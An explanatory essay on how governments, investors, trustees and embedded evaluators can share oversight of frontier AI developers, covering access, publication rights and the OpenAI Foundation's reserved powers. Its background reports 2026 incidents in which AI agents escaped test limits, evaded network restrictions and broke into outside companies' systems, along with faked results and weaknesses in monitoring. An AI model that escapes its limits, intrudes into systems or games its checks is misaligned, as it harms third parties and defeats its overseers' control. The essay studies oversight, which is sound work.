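# Shared oversight of frontier AI: how several parties can hold influence without running the project

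## What does it mean to oversee a frontier AI developer without running it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer is a company or public project that trains such models. Well-known examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The frontier keeps moving, and there is no settled way to define it in law. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed thresholds to determine which developers should have special duties. The thresholds would be reviewed at least once a year and would eventually be based on what a model can do instead of computing power.

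Executive control of an AI developer is the power to make and carry out day-to-day decisions, such as when a training run starts, how large it will be and whether the finished model goes on sale. Under shared oversight, several parties hold rights to check whoever has that power. Even a rich investor or a sovereign state can be a minority partner in this arrangement, meaning that it cannot make decisions alone and does not run the project.

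Several kinds of parties could share oversight of a developer. Investors fund it and, in an ordinary company, vote for the directors. Some developers also have trustees, such as those of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts as oversight from outside the board. Governments pass laws and go to court. Their specialist agencies test models, sometimes only because the developer agrees. OpenAI, for example, has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Outside assessors, such as the nonprofit METR, examine what models can do and how well a company guards against the dangers. Rival developers can also hold rights over one another.

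### The events of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) escaped the limits OpenAI had set for them in training and testing. They got past network restrictions, exchanged messages between test runs that should have stayed separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. No person directed the individual steps. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had entered the live systems of real organisations without permission. Meta also reported a smaller episode. METR had collected 44 incidents from major developers even before the summer, ranging from escapes to faked results, according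 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. He asked developers to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on common standards and limits on speed, and governments to seek some understanding with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic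 CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

By November the argument had moved to contracts, bills and courts. OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits, but still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

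### One training run, five degrees of influence

Suppose a developer plans a training run that will take months on many thousands of chips and cost so much that stopping halfway would be painful. The chief executive intends to start it on the first of March. A partner, perhaps an allied government, has some right over that decision, which could be any of five strengths.

If the partner has only a right to be told of the run afterwards, it gets a letter in April, when the run is already under way, and the letter doesn't change the run. The partner can still influence what happens next by complaining in public, withholding money, suing or pressing for a new law. Anthropic's proposed rules include a similar right for serious security incidents, which developers would have to report to an agency within 15 days. At present, such notice often comes late. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’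 cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that OpenAI and other firms have disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

If the letter comes in February, the partner can object before the plan is final. It can ask for a smaller run, get its own testers ready or warn the other partners. The developer may listen and start on the first of March anyway. Advance notice is only an information right, and it probably changes the decision only where the partner has something the developer wants, such as money, chips or political goodwill.

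A review right goes further by requiring the developer to show the partner its plan, receive an assessment and answer it. The partner cannot prevent the run, but it can force the executive to give reasons. An executive who must overrule a written warning in writing takes a personal risk that he would not face if the partner had stayed silent, and some plans will change for that reason alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to record every challenge before the decision, along with whether they accepted, overrode or ignored it. They regard the number of decisions that changed after a challenge as better evidence of control than the number of runs stopped.

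The next power is to delay or block a decision. A delay until June may be long enough to finish a safety test. A veto, the right to prevent a decision by refusing consent or by objecting, lets the partner hold out until the developer changes the terms, but does not let it order a different run. Much then depends on the default rule, which determines what happens when the parties do not agree. An understaffed partner that fails to respond loses its chance to stop the run if the rule lets the run go ahead after two weeks without an objection, but holds up the run if the rule requires its signature.

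*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) cites Amodei's argument of June 2026 that someone should block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety standards. Rosenbacke and colleagues would intervene earlier, by letting an independent supervisor halt any training run above a stated amount of computing power. As of October 2026, they knew of no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. They also want the power to stop tested, because they consider it only a claim until someone has used it or tried it out.

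A partner that can appoint or remove the person who decides doesn't need to argue about the March run. It can choose a chief executive who would never have planned it, and so influence every later decision, including those the contract doesn't cover. But this power is a clumsy way to stop one particular run, because dismissal takes time and causes upheaval, and the successor may start the run anyway. The developer can also hold this kind of power over its overseers, if it hires and pays the people who check it. Rosenbacke and colleagues test for this by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension.

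A party can hold one of the stronger powers among the five without holding the weaker ones. A partner with a veto but no information will not know when to use it. A board that can dismiss the chief executive but first hears of the run in April is in the same position on that run as the partner with the letter.

### The delegation problem

When one party acts on behalf of others, it usually knows more than they do about what it is doing, and it may want something different. For example, a homeowner cannot see the pipes behind the plaster, and the builder may prefer to fit cheap ones. Economists and political scientists call this the principal–agent problem; "delegation problem" is a plainer name. Because of this problem, the holder of executive control can depart from what the partners agreed ("drift") for a long time before anyone outside notices.

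Developers often know much more than outsiders about how their tests work, where their internal danger thresholds lie, how models improve with size and what the early signs of a catastrophe would look like. *Final Authority in AI Governance* presents this gap as a reason to place checks close to the developer, which seems right, but the gap also makes those checks hard to carry out. Long reports do not close the gap. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages on its models, but Amodei has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", which Ball (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

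The company and its partners also have different interests. In the eleven months to August 2026, Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion, according to an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. A company with commitments on that scale has reasons to start in March that its partners do not share. This can matter even when everyone acts in good faith, because an executive may want to wait and still fear that a rival will not.

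The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the problem. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, into its headquarters, and METR's 91-page account revealed much that was new. But OpenAI dictated the terms. It confined the inquiry to the week of the attack, out of two months of misbehaviour, and gave the researchers only a few days on site, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth, so outsiders have to rely on the company to learn what happened in the other weeks.

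Delegation also comes in chains. Society relies on governments, governments on laboratories, and boards on executives. A supervisor set over the laboratory adds another link, because the supervisor needs the laboratory's information and expertise, and the public can hardly judge whether the supervisor is any good. The developer itself may not understand what is happening, in which case a right to its information will not give the supervisor that understanding. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

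### Three kinds of power-sharing

Political scientists have studied for decades how parties that distrust one another can share power, mostly in countries with deep ethnic or religious divisions. In *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017) compiled a dataset of such arrangements worldwide from 1975 to 2010 and distinguished three purposes: giving all relevant groups access to important decisions, splitting up the policy process so that groups have some autonomy, and restraining those in power from abusing it. Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) found in *Safeguarding Democracy* that the three differ in how well they help democracies survive. They illustrate the three with everyday uses of the word "share". A family shares a special occasion by enjoying it together and shares an inheritance by dividing it, while motorists share the road by not crowding others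 off it.

Inclusive power-sharing gives several groups a share in the same offices or decisions. The standard example is a cabinet that includes all the main parties. Other examples are posts reserved for particular groups and a minority's veto over an issue such as language policy. An international AI project would be inclusive if its charter gave every member state a seat on the board that approves training runs.

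Dispersive power-sharing divides authority so that each party runs its own part, as in a federation. The division is often by territory but can also be by task. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) favours competing paths of AI development, where public, private and open-source models coexist and no one path dominates. Under such a scheme, a government with its own model has no vote at OpenAI but depends on it less.

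Constraining power-sharing limits what anyone in power may do. Independent courts, electoral commissions and civilian control of the army are the usual examples. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an attempt at constraint. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He is not asking for a seat on the board. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

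The difference matters most when the partners agree. If a member state can refuse the March run because it is a member, the arrangement is inclusive, and the run goes ahead once all the members want it. A statute that bars developers from starting such a run without an independent audit is a constraint, and it applies even if every partner wants to start.

### The case for sharing oversight, and the case against

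The main argument for shared oversight is that no single party should control such a powerful technology. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents, yet Hugging Face's systems were harmed when the tests went wrong. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a comparable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and nearly all of that would fall on people outside the company. A developer that bears a small part of the loss will tend to take too much risk. Other dangerous industries separate those who assess a risk from those who decide whether to take it, so that commercial pressure does not determine the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found in late 2025 that most AI developers had no such separation.

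Developers sometimes use similar words for a different idea. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have written that the safer future is one in which "power is broadly distributed", but they were arguing for wide access to AI. People can have access to a model without having a say over the next training run.

The first objection to shared oversight is that it is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Each partner with a right of review adds some delay, and if the delay binds only careful developers, careless ones gain ground. Amodei has this worry about authoritarian states. It is a serious objection to slowing one country or company alone, but a weaker objection to rules that bind all the leading developers.

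Companies also worry that evaluators working inside them could leak trade secrets to competitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks this is already one reason laboratories have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised. The fear is reasonable, but it is also a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not show its work, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which is the real reason for limiting access.

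The last objection is that shared power blurs responsibility. Graham and colleagues note that when all the main parties govern together, elections may become a weaker check on those in office. Accountability for the March run could weaken in the same way. If five partners approve the run and it ends badly, the chief executive can point to their approval, and each partner can say it relied on the chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore keep one named person answerable for each decision, however many others had reviewed it.

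## What can outside evaluators see, publish and stop?

Embedded evaluators inspect and report, but the developer decides whether to train or release a model. Any influence the evaluators have therefore comes from what they learn, whom they can tell and how much those people care. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised them a great deal of access, but the contracts that followed gave them less.

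### The September promises

Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* quotes Amodei's pledge to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the developer followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend. Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI on the same day, 12 September.

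Neither man defined the phrase. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workable standard: an evaluator should have the same access as an employee who does similar risk assessments, or as a senior alignment researcher. If the evaluator asks for more, the developer should either agree or give a specific reason for refusing. Under this standard, an evaluator has no claim to payroll records, but can read the messages in which engineers discuss a failed test if the company's own safety researchers can read them.

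Two trials earlier in the year had shown that such access helps evaluators find flaws in a company's monitoring. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found a flaw that caused the system to misclassify some of their traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester who only sent questions to the model over the internet would probably have missed it. From 21 July to 11 August METR and Redwood Research each put one researcher inside OpenAI for a similar exercise. The Straits Times reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

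### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary pact that leading AI companies signed in September. The table is based on OpenAI's and Apollo's descriptions, which thezvi quotes at length, and on the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

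| Assessor | What it examines | Extent | Who reads the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own software | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
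| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training by rewarding success) | The public, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, a handful of models | The public, for released models only; a board committee gets the full version |

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that hard testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during use inside the company, and that any attempt would be visible in their reasoning. OpenAI would badly need to know if any of these claims were false.

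OpenAI has a large say in which questions get asked, though, because both sides must agree on the scope of each engagement. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that scope. But it had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the agreed work is "less expansive". A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two sides agreeing what it will cover. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the first task on Amodei's list.

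Transluce gets access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the raw "chain of thought" (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers), many transcripts from past training and test runs, and a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), though the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI and so isn't neutral. Each of these grounds for withholding information is sensible, but together they could cover almost anything a developer preferred not to share.

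The short terms also matter. For the training run planned for March 1, a team that arrived in early December for six weeks would have left by mid-January, before the chief executive made his decision. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of further work in early 2027. That round would include information on how test results feed into decisions to release a model, which is much closer to what a minority partner wants to know.

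More access would not solve everything. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had far more transcripts than they could read, so they handed much of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, found the agents' work "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The team also could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. An evaluator with full employee access and a staff of six would still have too many transcripts to read, and this problem will get worse as developers run more agents.

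### Talking to staff

Employees know things that are never written down, and Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that they help evaluators find their blind spots. By her reading, only two of the four assessors can really talk to staff, and none can see Slack, where employees message one another. Apollo may speak to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

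Apollo may publish what it hears only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that her team had skipped a safety test to be ready for the first of March. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

There is a fair case for the rule, because engineers can be wrong about what other teams did, and a published rumour is hard to take back. But when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a remark, OpenAI learns that somebody made it, and may be able to guess who because the list of approved staff is short. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

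The engineer would also remember that by early October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had somehow shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety, and thezvi leaves open whether it was justified. The three have since said they fear OpenAI is retreating from its promise. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access during the week of the departure, when Altman had already promised far more in public. Korbak now calls the promise an "awkward overpromise".

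Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals, because the evidence is in OpenAI's own files. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, makes the wider point that, for now, AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), who supports AI whistleblowers for a living, goes further in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* and treats the dismissals as proof that self-policing is dangerous. The dismissals alone don't prove that, but they do give OpenAI's remaining staff a reason to be careful with evaluators, even if the company acted properly.

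### Who edits the report?

Before 2026, evaluators usually needed the developer's approval to publish. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on an open model, it made 17 recommendations under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it still needed the consent of OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish. After the monitoring exercise that summer, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not say what it had redacted.

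Amodei therefore asked for a real change when he wrote in his September essay that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, because they feared for their trade secrets, according to two people familiar with the talks. Three days later, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have shifted, according to one of Reuters' sources.

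Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it has made major redactions.

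The November contracts largely match what OpenAI said, and they are better than the summer contracts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control and can tell readers if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Readers who learn that evidence is missing at least know to trust the finding less, or to ask OpenAI why it was removed.

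A remaining problem is how broadly "confidential" can be defined. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what laboratories regard as vital intellectual property often overlaps with what outsiders need to judge a risk. For example, a method that makes a model more capable may well also make it harder to monitor.

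Factors other than contracts also shape a report. METR and Redwood say that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI, and that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They add that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. An evaluator who needs the company's goodwill for future access will soften some sentences without being asked, and no clause on editorial control can prevent that.

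### Who pays the evaluator?

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will red-team models (deliberately try to make them misbehave), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Its staff are to have access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. On paper, this arrangement is broader than anything OpenAI signed in November. But Anthropic said that many details were still unsettled, including what evaluators may see and how they report it. If Faculty counts as a new firm under the policy that Anthropic described to Reuters, Anthropic will have the right to approve Faculty's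 first reports.

Anthropic pays for the work directly, and it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic as saying that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources", which implies that it considers the present arrangement second best. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic will also bring in other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

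On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make an evaluator independent. No frontier AI company should own or govern it, it should have no other significant commercial business with such companies, and its pay should not depend on what it finds. Anthropic does not own Accenture, and a fixed fee does not depend on findings. The condition about other business is harder for Accenture to meet, because it earns its living by helping companies and governments adopt AI, experience that Anthropic presents as a qualification. A consultancy whose clients use Claude would hurt its own business by reporting that Claude was unsafe. Accenture's need to protect its reputation across many industries may keep it honest, but some auditors in other fields went easy on large clients despite having reputations to protect.

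The nonprofits have tried to solve this by refusing the companies' money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, only computing power, devices and desk space. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and was in talks to join Anthropic's scheme at its own expense. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. thezvi thinks Goodfire's engagement looks much like contract work because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, and that seems fair.

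A nonprofit that funds its own evaluations still depends on the developer for access, and can lose it. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team, for the stated purpose of screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and both developers choose which organisations to invite. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

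### How deep does the access go?

Researchers commonly sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, the tester can study the model's internal activity and its weights (the numbers set during training), and can train it further to see what changes.

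METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June went somewhat beyond the lowest grade. METR worked through a remote interface, but it also got the raw chain of thought, a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. The November agreements go further. Apollo and METR can examine checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), and Goodfire will examine the internals. None of the three grades includes access to people, documents or live monitoring systems, and that access is the main reason for placing an evaluator inside a company. An assessor with a model's complete weights could still be unaware that the team had switched off a monitor.

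A second scale measures how far a reader can rely on the result. It comes from AVERI, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI. AVERI's founding framework, "Frontier AI Auditing", has 47 co-authors and defines four AI Assurance Levels, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). At the first level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the fourth, they verify the developer's claims continuously, in a way that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive them.

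Apollo's four-month arrangement and Transluce's six-week one belong near the bottom of this scale, because both are temporary and OpenAI selects much of the material. A dishonest company could use that selection to steer assessors away from whatever it wanted to hide. Nothing suggests that OpenAI plans to do so, but gaps in the material can mislead assessors whatever their cause. The Hugging Face investigators received a reasonably complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had noticed gaps themselves. Less alert investigators would have published conclusions from partial data without knowing it. Faculty's work at Anthropic might rank higher, because Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement, but nobody can place it until the terms are public.

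A developer that knows an evaluator's questions in advance can also deceive the evaluator by training its model to answer them well. Some evaluators now keep their questions secret even while the test runs on the developer's model. William Isaac and colleagues at Google DeepMind write of one such scheme that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

### Can a published warning change a decision?

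The argument that publication is enough rests on the developer's own strong interest in finding holes in its monitoring before an agent does. OpenAI has written that the Hugging Face attack "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". After the summer's monitoring exercise, it told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, though nobody had forced it to. The two nonprofits had not verified the patches when they published, but the exercise does suggest that evaluators without any power can get a great deal fixed.

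Outside evaluators can get a company to fix a problem when the repair is easy and the company wants it anyway. It is much less clear that they can get a company to wait when they find that it should. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release but, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), could not properly check whether the final version of the safeguards worked. OpenAI said its own testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked, and it released the model. Although the institute is a government body with great technical expertise, its lack of an answer did not delay the launch.

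Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers on 20 February that OpenAI's monitors will miss an important part of what happens in the March run. The executives can act the same afternoon, but they are also the people who want to start the run. If they refuse, Transluce's terms let it raise concerns directly with the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the complete findings without redactions, and disputes over access, redactions and other conditions can also be referred to it. Because a committee can meet within days, this is probably the most valuable clause in the contract, provided the committee has the power and the will to overrule management.

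Everyone else acts more slowly. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish at least every quarter, which in this example could mean May. A government that reads the report then still needs a law that lets it act. Charnock and colleagues propose that serious concerns go first to the developer's board or another oversight body. Once embedded assessments have matured, the gravest concerns would also go to a government body, but only if the other mechanisms had failed to deal with them. A prosecutor needs a case, and bringing one takes time. California sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, citing what Bonta counted as 80 incidents of "loss of control", ITPro reports, and a judgment will take longer still. But courts can sometimes obtain what a redaction hides. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on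 a data breach, and a court could also order the release of an evaluator's notes.

Customers and investors can act quickly once they are alarmed, and both companies care about them, with large stock market listings ahead. But under Transluce's terms, customers and investors would learn nothing about the March run. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public reads about a model only once it is on sale. By then the training run is long finished, and if the danger lay in how agents behaved inside the company, as it did last summer, the harm may already have happened.

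The threat of a public report puts pressure on a developer before the report appears. An executive who expects to read in June that he ignored a written warning will take the warning more seriously in February. This is the best reason to care about editorial terms, since the threat is only as strong as the evaluator's right to publish. Charnock and colleagues ask that every public report list the recommendations that the developer has not yet addressed. Even one line disclosing an unresolved serious concern about an unreleased model would put some pressure on the executive without revealing a trade secret, but the ban on publishing results from internal models appears to rule it out.

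Voluntary embedded assessment also puts uneven pressure on companies, because one that admits evaluators risks an embarrassing report that a rival can avoid by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues expect this to make developers warier of taking part and more inclined to limit access, and they suggest careful contract design as a remedy. That will help with companies that are already willing to admit evaluators, but it does little about a company that prefers not to. Only a law or a binding agreement among the developers would get evaluators into that company.

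## Who holds reserved powers over a developer's decisions?

If OpenAI ignores a warning from Transluce, Transluce can take it to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can stop a release, which no outside evaluator can do. This is a reserved power, a strong right over a few decisions held by a body that leaves the rest to management. Anthropic has given a different kind of reserved power to a trust, and Microsoft once relied on a panel of experts to protect its contract with OpenAI.

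### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could object. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in return for a list of commitments.

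OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the stock, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. It controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what those shares and the accompanying contracts allow.

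The broadest power is over the company's directors. Only the Foundation's board can appoint them, and it can also remove them. Both states' texts call the appointment power "sole" but don't use that word for removal, so someone else may also be able to remove directors. The Foundation keeps these powers as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give them up.

The Foundation can also veto six kinds of change to the company's structure. For example, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to alter the mission, sell the business or create new shares that vote for directors. These vetoes stop the company from quietly removing its overseer, but they don't apply to ordinary decisions to train or release a model.

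OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the right to review how the company develops and deploys models. It can also order safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the directors regularly receive.

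It is less clear whether the committee could stop the training run planned for the first of March. Its power to halt covers the release of models and AI systems, not training. But OpenAI also committed to signing a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and the review right it refers to includes model development. The committee could block the run if that contract covers training and requires its consent, but not if it can only halt releases. OpenAI has not published the contract. Whether the committee's power extends beyond releases matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models in a test.

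A further undertaking requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, so a director who wants to start in March can still argue that humanity benefits from faster progress. The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings used to say that AI should benefit humanity "safely". A scholar of nonprofits writing in The Conversation noticed that the filing for 2024 had dropped the word, which makes the director's argument a little easier.

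The attorneys general received mainly information rights. Senior people from the company must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must supply timely information for those meetings and publish a report on its mission at least annually. California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors, and can hire experts to review the proposed change at the Foundation's expense. California cannot veto the change, but the notice gives it time to go to court. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she would sue if she had to (*Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, Delaware Public Media, 2025).

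### Has the Foundation used them?

When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said the committee had also caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

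Kolter also testified about informal delays. If OpenAI waits for the committee's final review before releasing a model, an unanswered question delays the release, and the committee doesn't have to use its power to halt it. This arrangement suits a part-time overseer. But Kolter did not say publicly which models he meant or what worried the committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped something dangerous or asked for two extra weeks of testing.

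Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, reviewed the undertakings in September. It rated five of the 20 as met and eight as presumably met, often without evidence either way for the latter. For example, it rated the committee's approval right as presumably met while noting that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contract behind it. The report found signs of possible breach in three undertakings: the duty to consider only the mission on safety, the duty to supply the Foundation with staff and resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

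The Hugging Face attack is their main reason for doubt. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later, after a patch, the company resumed its cyber tests. The committee exists to oversee safety decisions like these. The authors could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. If nobody had, it could not have used its power to intervene at the time, and if somebody had, it has more to explain. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

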